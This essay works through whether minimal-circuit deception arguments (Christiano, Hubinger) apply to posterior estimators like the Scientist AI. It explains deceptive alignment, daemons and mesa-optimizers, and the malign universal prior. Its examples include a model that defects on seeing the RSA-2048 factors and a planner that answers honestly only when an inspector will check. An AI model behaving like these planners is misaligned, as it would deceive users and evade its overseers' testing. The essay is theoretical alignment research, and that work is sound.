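# Do minimal-circuit deception arguments apply to AI systems that answer arbitrary probability questions?

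## What are minimal circuits, hidden aims and posterior queries?

A minimal circuit is the smallest network of logic gates that performs a given task to a given standard. Such circuits entered AI safety theory when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a reasoner that has its own aims and does the task well only as long as doing so serves them. Evan Hubinger argued a year later that it could, if the task is so varied that the smallest circuit does some learning internally. Researchers have since begun work on AI systems whose only task is to give the correct probability of any statement in any context. Few tasks are more varied than that, so Hubinger's argument seems a natural fit for these systems.

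### Circuits and their size

Bun (2023), in *Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation*, defines a Boolean circuit as a directed graph without cycles. The circuit takes in bits, each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of the one or two bits it receives, and the last gates produce the output. Since no wire leads back to an earlier gate, each gate computes once, and the circuit computes one fixed function on inputs of one fixed length. Its size is the number of its gates, though Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 2*, counts only the AND and OR gates.

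The size of a minimal circuit depends on the accuracy required. For example, a circuit can report whether two bits, x and y, differ by computing x OR y, computing x AND y, negating the second result, and joining it to the first with a final AND. This takes four gates, and no circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it with fewer. If the circuit only has to be right on three of the four possible input pairs, a single OR gate is enough, because x OR y is wrong only when both bits are 1. One gate is the minimum at this 75 percent accuracy, since a circuit with no gates can only output one of the inputs or a constant, which is right on two pairs.

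What counts as minimal also depends on which inputs are used to measure performance. If the pair (1, 1) never comes up, the OR gate scores perfectly, and the measurement doesn't constrain its output on (1, 1). Here that output is simply wrong, but a circuit could fail much more seriously on an untested input.

Circuit size measures the amount of computation, unlike program length, which measures only the instructions. A few lines of code can search for the factors of a large number by looping through every candidate, but a circuit cannot contain loops, so it needs gates for every trial.

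Running time is more closely related to circuit size. Trevisan (2014), in *Notes for Lecture 3*, proves that circuits of polynomial size can simulate every polynomial-time computation, so a fast program always yields a reasonably small circuit. But the two measures can differ. Gates that do not depend on one another can work simultaneously, so a large circuit may finish quickly. And because a circuit handles inputs of only one length, its designer can build in facts about that length that no single program for all lengths could hold. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, open their chapter on circuits with a quotation that imagines a separate program for each input size of a famously hard problem, each very short and fast. The extreme case is a lookup table, a circuit that stores answers instead of computing them. A table for questions 20 bits long holds 2^20 answers, a little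 over a million, and each additional bit doubles that number.

### Predictors that predict well for another reason

People build modern predictors by searching through a vast number of candidates for one that has made good predictions in the past, then using it on new cases. The search scores only outputs, so a candidate that simply computes good predictions gets the same score as one containing a planner that makes good predictions because they serve some further end, such as staying in use. Christiano worries that if conditions later change so that good predictions no longer serve that end, the planner may put out "predictions" that do, at the user's expense.

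Christiano called such a planner a daemon. Later authors prefer "learned optimizer" or "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. A learned optimizer need not be harmful. A chess network that looks several moves ahead may well be one, and it does what its owner wants if its objective is to win at chess. Problems arise when the model's objective favors the same outputs as the intended one during testing but not elsewhere. In the sense that matters for minimal circuits, a system is deceptive if it performs well on the inputs used to measure performance but, on some other input, produces outputs optimized for a different end. The lone OR gate is not deceptive by this definition, because its output on (1, 1) is wrong but not optimized for any end.

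In the comments on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that human evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced creatures that like tasty food and the company of friends. Those tastes used to lead to descendants, and they persist even where they no longer do. He suggested that a minimal circuit might well have similar tastes, since pursuing a useful subgoal directly takes less computation than reasoning back from the ultimate goal every time. Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An "upstream" daemon pursues something that causes good performance in the training conditions, as a liking for food causes survival. A "downstream" daemon pursues something that results from good performance, so it performs well in order to get it.

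Christiano thought his argument was plausible only against downstream daemons. He thought upstream daemons were much more likely to arise but much easier to handle, because developers can probe a broad range of situations like the ones they care about. A downstream daemon is an adversary that looks for the first opportunity to defect without the developers noticing. Christiano admitted that the division is not clean, but it limits the scope of his claim. A minimal circuit might contain no downstream daemons and still pursue the wrong thing when circumstances change.

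### Why simplicity is not enough

One might hope to keep planners out by using a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions. Solomonoff induction, the purest form of this, predicts by averaging over all programs that fit the data so far, with weight 2^−L for a program L bits long. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

Christiano was "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for this scheme, and he traced the problem to "too much compute". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives the argument at greater length. The rules of a whole universe can fit into very few bits. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces very rich patterns from simple rules on a grid of cells. If such a universe runs for long enough, agents with preferences will quite likely appear somewhere in it. If those agents realize that someone is using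 their universe to make predictions, and they want to influence what that someone does, they have an incentive to alter the program's output. The program keeps a good deal of weight because it is short, and the prior does not penalize it for simulating aeons of history.

Not everyone accepts this. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so reasoners inside a computable program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth recounts a different objection he once held. He thought that a distribution that correctly weighs the chance of being in a simulation is reasoning well, and that it seems odd to call this an attack. He has since come some way towards Christiano's view. I would not call the matter settled, but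 it is clear enough that the weak spot is using a measure that ignores running time, since it does not penalize programs for containing an enormous amount of reasoning.

A speed prior partly addresses this problem by also favouring programs that run quickly, for instance by dividing each program's weight by the number of steps it takes. Selecting for small circuits goes further by ignoring description length altogether. Every operation needs a gate, so a circuit that simulated a civilization would need a great many. Christiano therefore suspects that daemons stop being a problem "if we exclusively select for computational efficiency".

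### The question and the intuition behind it

He asked, "Can the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem be a daemon?" His example was the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour at some level of accuracy.

His intuition was that it cannot. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates, of which 900 compute a prediction and 100 compute whether predicting well is worthwhile. On every input that counts towards performance, those 100 gates output "yes". If we replace them with a constant "yes", the remaining 900 gates perform just as well, so the original circuit was not minimal. The smaller circuit also can't decide to stop predicting well, because it no longer has the gates that made that decision.

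Christiano made a related argument that if a daemon solves the problem, some computation inside it does the actual work, and a smaller circuit could consist of that computation alone. He pointed to a post by Jessica Taylor, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, in which an agent wants to design a rocket to Neptune. The agent can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, but they may also include robots programmed to serve alien values. If the aliens can design a rocket, though, the simulation contains knowledge of rocket design somewhere, and one would like to have it without the aliens. Taking the smallest circuit in effect means considering every possible way of extracting that knowledge.

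The argument is persuasive when the circuit uses separate gates for deliberation and prediction, but much less so when it uses the same gates for both, because removing shared gates would damage the predictions.

Christiano listed two difficulties with the claim. He ranked its imprecision as the more serious, since "daemon" and "optimization" have no agreed definitions, and he hoped better ones would emerge during the work. He also expected to have to restrict the claim to "generic" problems, meaning those that do not have a goal-directed reasoner built into them from the start. One commenter illustrated the need for this restriction with the task of simulating whatever machine the input describes. If the input describes an agent, the minimal circuit for that task has to simulate an agent.

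His other difficulty is that the parts of a computation can be hopelessly tangled. In the extreme case, the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated. The circuit gives the usual outputs, but no efficient procedure can turn it into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. The natural way to prove the claim would be to describe such a procedure, so obfuscation rules out any efficient constructive proof and, with it, most of the obvious strategies. But the claim requires only that a smaller circuit exists, and a proof could still establish that without showing how to find one.

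Christiano did not think the question was very important in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures involve a strong simplicity prior. He cited weight sharing in neural networks, which uses the same stored numbers in many places, so a short description can specify a large computation. He studied minimal circuits because he saw deep similarities to more important problems and had unusually strong intuitions about this one. Training does not return minimal circuits, so a result about them applies to a trained network only to the extent that training resembles a search for small circuits.

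### Priors, posteriors and queries

These systems estimate Bayesian posteriors. A prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data come in. Conditioning on the data multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the posterior.

Suppose a packet of seeds is either ordinary, so each seed sprouts with probability 1/2, or treated, so every seed sprouts. The prior probability is 3/4 for ordinary and 1/4 for treated. The dataset is two seeds, both of which sprouted. The probability of that result is 1/4 for an ordinary packet and 1 for a treated one. Multiplying these by the priors gives 3/16 and 4/16, and dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 3/7 for ordinary and 4/7 for treated.

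A query is a pair (x, y), and its answer is the probability of statement y given context x. With no context, the probability that a third seed sprouts is 3/7 × 1/2 + 4/7 = 11/14, or about 0.79. With the context "the third seed sprouts", the probability that the packet is treated is 4/7 divided by 11/14, which is 8/11, or about 0.73. With the context "the third seed fails", that probability is zero. The context is only a supposition and doesn't change the dataset, so one posterior can answer many queries.

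With two hypotheses, anyone can do this calculation on paper. With 30 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations to sum over, and a model of the world has vastly more than 30, so computing each answer from scratch is infeasible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes amortized inference as the plausible solution, which means training a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and the network then answers each query quickly. Its output, Q(y | x), should be close to the posterior P_n(y | x), where n is the number of observations in the dataset. A single network of limited size has to answer every query.

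### The Scientist AI

The leading proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, which the research organization LawZero is building. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe two components, an estimator of probabilities and a generator that proposes hypotheses and explanations for the estimator to judge. They want a highly intelligent system with no goals and few ways to act on the world, so they specify consequence-invariant training, which never selects an estimator for the effects its deployed answers have on the world. The training data also distinguish facts from assertions, so that "Newton said he had an apple" is not treated as "Newton had an apple". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the formal version, where the estimator is called the Predictor, and derive a bound on the probability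 that training yields a dangerous one. They recognize that an inner optimizer might form in the Predictor's weights and steer its safety-critical answers.

A preference for simplicity enters this design through the prior. Bengio and colleagues intend a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions. That preference helps determine the posterior, and so which answers count as correct, but not which network computes them. A hidden agent could in principle appear either as a hypothesis to which the posterior gives weight, as Xu describes, or as a planner inside the network that approximates the posterior. Christiano's question about circuits concerns the second case.

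The question is also well-formed for the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues define on a fixed family of queries of bounded length. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and its answers have a fixed number of binary digits. With a finite vocabulary, it is therefore a function from finite bit strings to finite bit strings, which is what a Boolean circuit computes. Applying the question to the Predictor is an inference from Christiano's post, which predates the Scientist AI and does not discuss it.

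Fix, then, a prior, a dataset, a query set and a query distribution w, which says how much each query counts towards measured performance. For some permitted error ε, consider the smallest circuit C whose answers satisfy

Σ w(x, y) · |C(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the query set. Can this circuit be deceptive, close to the posterior on the queries that carry weight while its answers to others serve a different end? And if it can, would it help to concentrate w on a narrower range of questions, or to fix in advance a set of queries that the estimator has to answer?

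## How can the smallest circuit for many tasks be deceptive?

Hubinger's answer relies on tasks that a small circuit can do only by learning. Suppose the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks takes in training data, searches for a model that fits the data, and runs the model it finds. The gates that do the search count towards the circuit's size, so the search has to use few gates, but it need not favour models that are small or honest. If it selects a deceptive model for one of the tasks, the circuit's answers on that task are deceptive, even though the circuit is still the smallest one for the whole set.

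Hubinger (2019) turns this into a short proof in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, work he did at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. He notes that experiments on current training methods might also shed light on the question, but could miss problems that appear only in far more capable systems. He therefore considers systems with perfect capabilities, and accepts that this can hide problems that only weak systems have.

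### Why penalizing computation looked promising

Hubinger starts from "deceptive alignment", a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which he co-wrote. In deceptive alignment, a learned optimizer models the objective that training rewards and works out that scoring poorly will get it modified, so it scores well to avoid modification. In the paper's toy example, training rewards a model for reaching point A, but the model's own objective is to reach point B. If that objective extends beyond the current episode, the model's best strategy is to go to A in training and to B afterwards. In Christiano's terms, such a model is a downstream daemon.

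Hubinger says the proof needs only deceptive behaviour, where a model generalizes so badly that it produces "a malign failure". A model can do this without ever having reasoned about its training. In the comments, he gives the extreme case of a model that keeps its loss as low as possible until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, then acts catastrophically. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and testers who don't know its factors cannot test for this behaviour.

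He thinks a simplicity prior favors such models, though he warns in a footnote that this reasoning "does not straightforwardly generalize to actual machine learning systems". Many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple objectives, and the simplest program for a complex enough task is likely to be one of them. Such an optimizer can often gain from being selected, for example by getting a chance to defect, so it performs well in training. Most simple objectives are not what the developers intended, so the program is unlikely to be aligned.

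But a program that waits for an opportunity has to keep checking for it. The RSA model must multiply candidate factors and compare the product with the challenge number. The instructions for this take only a few lines, so a simplicity prior barely penalizes them, but the multiplication takes many gates that an aligned model doesn't need. Heavy penalties on computation might therefore remove deceptive models and leave aligned ones, which is the hope behind Christiano's question.

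Hubinger conjectures that the fastest program for a task will not be deceptive, and he takes "fastest programs" to mean minimal circuits. That fits if speed means total work, since a computer can evaluate a circuit in time proportional to its number of gates, as Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023) point out in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*. It fits less well if speed means elapsed time because, as Hubinger notes in the comments, a minimal circuit has to economize on width (gates working side by side) as well as depth (gates working one after another).

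### Tasks and deception in symbols

Hubinger models a task T as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a situation that changes step by step in response to someone's actions. It has five parts:

- a set X of states;
- a set A of actions;
- a starting distribution p, where p(x) is the probability that the task begins in state x;
- a transition function P, where P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′;
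- a reward r(a | x) for taking action a in state x.

The word "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier.

A policy π maps each state to an action, so a circuit can compute a policy. V_T(π) is the expected total reward of π on task T, and V_T(π | x) is the expected total reward if the task begins in state x.

One of Hubinger's examples is the task "classify this image according to this training data". The state can consist of some labelled images and a new one, the action is a label for the new image, and the reward is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. In this setup, the task ends after one step.

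A posterior query can be put in the same form, though Hubinger does not discuss one. The state is the query (x, y), the action is a reported probability q, and the reward is −|q − P_n(y | x)|. If the query weights w add up to 1, they can be the starting distribution. Requiring the weighted error to be at most ε is then the same as requiring the expected reward to be at least −ε.

Hubinger supposes there is a test D(π, x) that is true when the policy π behaves deceptively in state x, but never specifies how to carry it out. A policy is deceptive on a task if the test is true in at least one of the task's states, even if the task assigns that state no probability, as with the factors of RSA-2048.

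### The two premises

Take a set S of tasks, |S| of them in all, and a required average performance B. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit for which

(1/|S|) · Σ V_T(π_learn) ≥ B,

where the sum runs over the tasks in S. Hubinger makes two assumptions about it. Premise 1 is that π_learn works by searching for a good policy and then running what it finds. Premise 2 is that on some task T_bad in S, the policy it finds is deceptive.

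In support of premise 1, Hubinger observes that people train a model when they face tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". A circuit that must handle many different training sets may likewise do best by training a model internally. He expects learning to require a smaller circuit than storing answers when there are many tasks, but a larger one when there are few.

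He also cites Ortega and colleagues, who argue that a predictor of limited capacity can start learning internally even when all its data come from a single source. One reader asked how this related to a model that searches. Hubinger replied that a learning algorithm is a type of search algorithm, so his "search" covers any procedure that turns data into a model. This broad definition makes premise 1 easier to satisfy but premise 2 harder. Fitting a straight line to points counts as search in this sense, but it produces only a slope and an intercept, which can't plan. For both premises to hold, the models that the inner search considers must include planners.

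His argument for premise 2 relies on simplicity. If real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, then any fast training procedure has to select models at least partly for simplicity, and the arguments against simplicity priors apply to the models that the inner search finds. He therefore thinks that whether minimal circuits are safe depends on whether fast training procedures are safe. Readers who reject those arguments will need other grounds for premise 2. Even if the arguments are sound, a search inside a small circuit works at a much smaller scale than Solomonoff induction, which can run a simulated universe for aeons.

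More recent work gives some support to the idea that learning can prefer a simple wrong model to a complicated right one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v that fits the data slightly better. Each has an average loss ℓ and a complexity λ, which is lower when a broader region of nearby weights works about as well. Using a result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, they show that, to leading order, Bayesian inference over the weights prefers u as long as

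n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)),

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and the misaligned solution stays ahead until there are about 9,100 examples. An inner search that behaved like this, on tasks that supply a few hundred examples each, would return the misaligned model even though the data favour the aligned one.

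The theory describes Bayesian inference, and other kinds of search may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which ordinary training followed a similar course. Transformers learning linear regression first approached a simpler, general solution and later converged to one that memorized. But a misaligned solution may be only a crude rule of thumb. Premise 2 requires a model whose outputs serve a different goal, and this mechanism alone does not produce one.

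### Why the cheapest search need not find the cheapest model

Hubinger argues that a minimal circuit may still find a model with room for scheming, because "the fastest search algorithm does not produce the fastest model." This is a reply to the argument that a minimal circuit should search for models too lean to scheme, since it needs gates to run whatever model it finds.

A circuit that learns needs some gates to search for a model and others to run the model it finds. The gates that run it must be able to handle any model the search might return. The model itself is only a pattern of bits on the wires between the two parts, so a wasteful or scheming model adds no gates as long as it fits. If the search accepted only leaner models, the part that runs them could shrink, but a more selective search also takes more gates. A minimal circuit therefore uses a more selective search only if that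 saves more gates than it adds.

Christiano's pruning argument therefore fails for such a circuit. The argument relies on removing gates used only for deliberation, and a circuit that learns has no such gates. The same gates run a deceptive model on one task and honest models on the others, so removing them would ruin the circuit's performance on those other tasks.

Complexity theory gives another reason to expect the gap, though Hubinger does not appeal to it. A set of training examples defines what complexity theorists call a partial function, one whose outputs are specified for only some inputs. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, cite a 2020 result by Ilango that finding the smallest circuit for a partial function is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used conjecture says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential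 time to solve. If the hypothesis is true, a fast inner search cannot in general be relied on to find the smallest model that fits its data. However, the result concerns the hardest cases, and a fast search might still do well on the data that come up in practice.

### Joining the tasks into one

So far π_learn is the smallest circuit for a set of tasks, while Christiano asked about a single problem. Hubinger closes the gap by joining the tasks in S into one task T*:

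- The states of T* are all the states of all the tasks, each tagged with the task it comes from, so that no two tasks share a state. Mathematicians call this a disjoint union.
- In each state, the available actions and their rewards are the same as in the original task.
- The starting probability of each state is its probability in the original task divided by |S|. In effect, T* picks one of the tasks at random, with equal chances, and then starts it in the usual way.
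- Transitions within a task keep their original probabilities, and transitions between tasks have probability 0.
- The required performance B* equals B.

Because T* never moves from one task to another, a policy that starts in a state of task T can expect exactly what it could expect there before. The policy's expected reward on the combined task is therefore

V_T*(π) = Σ_T Σ_x (p_T(x)/|S|) · V_T(π | x) = (1/|S|) · Σ_T V_T(π).

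The inner sum runs over the states of one task and gives V_T(π), and the outer sum runs over the tasks. So performance on T* is average performance on S.

A circuit therefore reaches B* on T* if and only if it reaches an average of B on S. This means the minimal circuit is the same in both cases, so the minimal circuit for T* is π_learn. By premise 2, π_learn is deceptive in some state of T_bad. That state is also a state of T*, so the minimal circuit for T* is deceptive.

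The step is valid, with two small provisos. First, if several circuits tie for smallest, the conclusion applies to each one that satisfies the premises. Second, if two of the original tasks shared a state and nothing in the circuit's input distinguished them, the tags would add new information, and a different circuit might become the smallest. This does not arise in Hubinger's main example when each task has its own training data, because the data already distinguish the tasks.

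### An example with three tasks

Suppose a circuit has to determine which mushrooms are edible, which rivers will flood, and which bridges need repair. Each task supplies a fixed set of labelled examples and then a new case, and performance is the fraction of new cases the circuit gets right. The circuit must average 0.9 across the tasks.

A circuit with a built-in model for one task takes 500 gates and is honest. Choosing between two built-in models takes 10 more gates, and choosing between three takes 20. The alternative is a learner that tries five candidate models on the examples, at 80 gates per candidate, and uses a general-purpose part of 700 gates to run the first one that fits well enough. The learner takes 1,100 gates in all.

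On mushrooms and rivers the learner finds honest models. On bridges, the first candidate that fits is a planner. It answers correctly when the record shows that an engineer will visit the bridge, and otherwise gives whichever answer serves its own goal. The ninth candidate on the list is an honest bridge model that takes less computation to run. A more thorough learner could try nine candidates, spend 20 gates comparing their running costs, and keep the leanest that fits. Leaner models would let the general-purpose part shrink to 600 gates, for a total of 1,340. Suppose that these invented figures cover all the serious contenders:

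| Circuit | Gates | Mushrooms | Rivers | Bridges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in models, guesses on bridges | 1,010 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Learner with five candidates | 1,100 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Learner with nine candidates | 1,340 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Three built-in models | 1,520 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The smallest circuit that reaches 0.9 is the learner with five candidates, and it is deceptive on bridges. The thorough learner is larger because it uses 340 more gates to find its models and only 100 fewer to run them. Yet the smallest circuit for bridges alone has 500 gates and is honest.

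We can combine the tasks by choosing mushrooms, rivers or bridges with equal probability and then drawing a case from the chosen task. A mushroom that made up 3 percent of the mushroom cases now makes up 1 percent of all cases. The learner's expected score is (0.96 + 0.95 + 0.82)/3 = 0.91, the same as its average before. The other scores also equal their earlier averages, so the learner is the smallest circuit for the combined task too, and it is still deceptive on bridges.

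If the only tasks were mushrooms and rivers, two built-in models would score 0.95 with 1,010 gates and beat the learner. Joining those two tasks would give a single task whose minimal circuit is honest, by the same equations. Adding the third task makes learning the method that needs the fewest gates, even before the tasks are joined.

The example also shows how a circuit can be deceptive and still meet the bound. The planner gets many bridges wrong, but good scores on the other tasks raise the average enough to pass. If the required average were 0.93, the five-candidate learner would fail and the honest learner with nine candidates would be the smallest to pass. Raising the required average works only if the bad answers affect the score. If every bridge in the task were due for a visit, the planner could score 0.94, and the learner would average 0.95 and pass, but it would still be deceptive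 about a bridge that no engineer was going to visit.

### What the proof leaves to the premises

A commenter on the post observed that the proof uses no property of deception. Any other test could replace D. If D(π, x) meant "calls a poisonous mushroom edible", the same steps would show that the minimal circuit for the combined task makes that mistake whenever the minimal circuit for the set does. The proof requires only that the circuit be the smallest to reach some average performance on the set and be deceptive on at least one of the tasks, so it doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches.

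The commenter concluded that two open problems are equivalent. The first is whether there is a set of tasks for which the minimal circuit that achieves some average performance is deceptive on at least one task. The second is whether there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. Hubinger's construction turns an example of the first into an example of the second. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member.

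Hubinger agreed that the proof generalizes, but replied that it rests on assumptions he would be "a lot less confident" about in other situations. He said the story about search is meant to make the assumptions about π_learn and T_bad plausible. That reading seems right, because the proof transfers deception from a set of tasks to a single task, and the two premises have to establish that the deception exists in the first place.

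The equations hold for any number of tasks, even nearly identical ones. Variety matters to premise 1, because when the tasks differ, a circuit that learns to solve them might be smaller than one that stores a separate solution for each.

Both premises must hold for the same circuit at the same level of performance. Hubinger suggests that once you have a set of tasks for which search is the fastest method, "you just need to also include" a task on which the search yields deceptive behaviour. But adding a task changes the average score, which can change which circuits qualify. The smallest circuit for the larger set might search more carefully, or handle the new task separately. This is less likely when the set is large. If scores run from 0 to 1, complete failure on one task in a thousand lowers the average by at most 0.001, so the original circuit will probably still qualify, although a smaller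 one might now qualify too.

Hubinger's conclusion also requires the task to be natural. Christiano had already excluded tasks with a goal-directed reasoner built into them, because they make it easy to construct a deceptive minimal circuit. Hubinger considers his combined task natural because it needs only an environment diverse enough to involve some learning to learn, and many realistic environments may be that diverse. A critic could grant this and still doubt that T_bad is natural, because learning that uses little computation has to produce a deceptive model on T_bad without the task itself requiring one.

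Joining the tasks changes nothing for an estimator of posteriors, because its query distribution already combines every kind of question into a single one-step task with one performance bound. Whether the argument applies to such an estimator therefore depends on whether the two premises are true of it.

### A circuit that looks for good policies

Hubinger acknowledges that his minimal circuit is "sort of trying to do the right thing". It searches for a policy that solves the problem, and on most tasks it may find a good one. It goes wrong on tasks where the easiest policy to find is deceptive. The circuit as a whole need not have its own goal or perform well in order to achieve something else. In the bridge example, the hidden goal belongs to the planner, which exists only while the circuit works on bridges.

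This makes the result a weaker answer to Christiano's question in one respect. He worried about a circuit that decides whether to cooperate, and Hubinger's circuit makes no such decision until its search has produced something that can. Hubinger still considers the circuit unsafe because it "produces outputs that are systematically optimized for values other than the ones we want". For example, a town council that asks about a bridge gets the planner's answer, regardless of the purpose of the rest of the circuit.

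Hubinger distinguishes this problem from the one in his earlier work, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which is about the danger that a trained model has the wrong objective. The minimal circuit suggests that a learned search process can be dangerous even when it is looking for the right thing. Hubinger attributes the failure to the fact that selecting for a small circuit did not make the circuit's own search favor small circuits. He leaves open whether selecting for some other measure could make the circuit's own search favor that measure too.

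He allows that penalties on computation might still be part of a solution, but he thinks his counterexample rules out relying on them alone, because any learning inside the circuit "won't inherit any safety guarantees".

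## Must a system that answers any probability question learn and search internally?

Hubinger's first premise is that the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks searches for a model and then runs it. A posterior estimator that answers arbitrary queries does have to learn, in the sense that its answers must correctly reflect data that first appears in the context. Whether it also has to search through candidate models is much less clear, and Hubinger's argument requires a search that could find a planner.

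### Queries that contain learning problems and programs

A context can hold a training set. Suppose it lists 20 mushrooms, with the features of each and whether it is poisonous, and then gives the features of a 21st. If y is the statement "mushroom 21 is poisonous", the query is a classification task of the kind Hubinger had in mind. The correct answer is

P_n(y | x) = Σ_h P_n(h | x) · P_n(y | x, h),

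where the sum runs over the rules h that might connect features with poison. Rules that fit the 20 examples well gain weight at the expense of the others. An estimator that gets this right for every possible list is learning from the list, even though its weights never change.

Some lists of examples require no learning. If the fixed dataset already shows which mushrooms are poisonous, 20 more examples barely change the answer, and a circuit can have the rule built in. The examples matter when the dataset doesn't determine the rule, as with a newly discovered species, a private code or a newly invented card game. People may seldom ask such questions, but a query set that allows any statement in any context contains a vast number of them.

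Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could in principle reproduce the predictions of an ordinary language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). For any opening of a text, they form one statement per possible next token, which is true if the text continues with that token. The posterior probabilities of these statements give the language model's distribution. They have not tested this on a trained system. If they are right, the estimator's queries can include texts that give a few worked examples and stop before the next answer.

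Statements can also be about computation, since the Predictor's language includes mathematics and code, and the posterior for a program's output may be exactly 0 or 1. One way to check a statement such as "this program prints 1 within 10^12 steps" is to run the program. Capping the length of queries does little to limit that work, because each extra digit in the number of steps multiplies it by ten.

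Bengio and colleagues do not assume that the Predictor settles every statement about programs, because deduction can take a lot of computation. It can instead report a probability between 0 and 1, which leaves some error. If statements about programs carry 1 percent of the total weight, answering 1/2 to all of them adds at most 0.005 to the weighted error. A circuit with a permitted error of 0.01 may be able to stay within that limit while answering this way, and it would then need no gates for running programs.

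### How hard the correct answers are to compute

Most of what complexity theorists know about the difficulty of such queries concerns Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given its "parents", the variables that point to it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

Pr[X_1, …, X_k] = Π Pr[X_i | parents of X_i].

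Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the values of others. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the main results. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, because a Bayesian network can encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes it true. A fast algorithm for exact inference would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

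Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. This holds whether the answer must lie within ε of the true probability p or between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Randomized algorithms cannot solve the problem in polynomial time either, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

Dan Roth later showed that the second kind of approximation is as hard as counting all of a formula's solutions, which theorists believe is much harder than deciding whether one exists. His earlier paper, *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993), showed that counting is intractable even for Horn formulas, which consist of simple if-then rules, even though a computer can decide in linear time whether such a formula has a solution.

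Rough answers can be as hard to compute as exact ones. Take a formula φ about k fair coins, and add one more fair coin, c. Let the context be "either c is heads and φ is true, or c is tails and all k other coins are heads". If s of the 2^k outcomes make φ true, then s + 1 equally likely outcomes fit the context, and c is heads in s of them. The probability that c is heads is therefore s/(s + 1), which is 0 if φ has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. An estimator whose error was below 1/4 on every such query would therefore decide whether any given formula has a solution.

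These results concern algorithms that work at every input length. Extending them to circuits requires assuming that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve satisfiability either, which most complexity theorists believe. Under that assumption, an estimator accurate on every query of this kind would have to be enormous.

But a minimal circuit only has to reach a target average performance, and worst-case hardness doesn't determine how hard the typical query is. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, link the hardness to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. As Huggins explains, their randomized algorithm is fast if changing the values of a variable's parents never multiplies the probability of any of its values by too much. If the chance of rain is 0.2 at high pressure and 0.6 at low pressure, the ratio is 3, which is small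 enough. The output of a logic gate can go from probability 0 to probability 1, so its ratio is infinite.

Extreme probabilities also make sampling difficult. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that a standard sampling method needs a finite number of trials only if the probability in question is not zero, and determining whether it is zero is NP-hard. Huggins concludes that determinism is the main obstacle. Many questions about weather or disease may therefore be tractable, but the Scientist AI is also meant to judge proofs and programs, which are deterministic.

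The hardness results do not favour learning over other methods, because a learner inside a circuit is also made of gates. If no small circuit can answer some class of queries, a small learner can't answer them either. Given the usual assumptions, the results rule out a small circuit that is accurate on every query, so any estimator of practical size must use methods that fail on some queries.

### Why not build the answers in?

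In the comments on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why the fastest program would learn a policy when it could have the policy hard-coded. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if they could find one. Choosing the smallest circuit amounts to finding that program. Requiring the circuit to be minimal removes deception because deception wastes computation, and it should also remove the search for the same reason, leaving only the result. For a set of tasks, Shah suggested nested if-statements that identify the task and then run the best policy for it.

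He illustrated the point with a giant lookup table. In a deterministic environment, the table only has to store the best sequence of actions, because no other situation ever comes up. An estimator's table needs an entry for every query, because each query is a separate one-step task.

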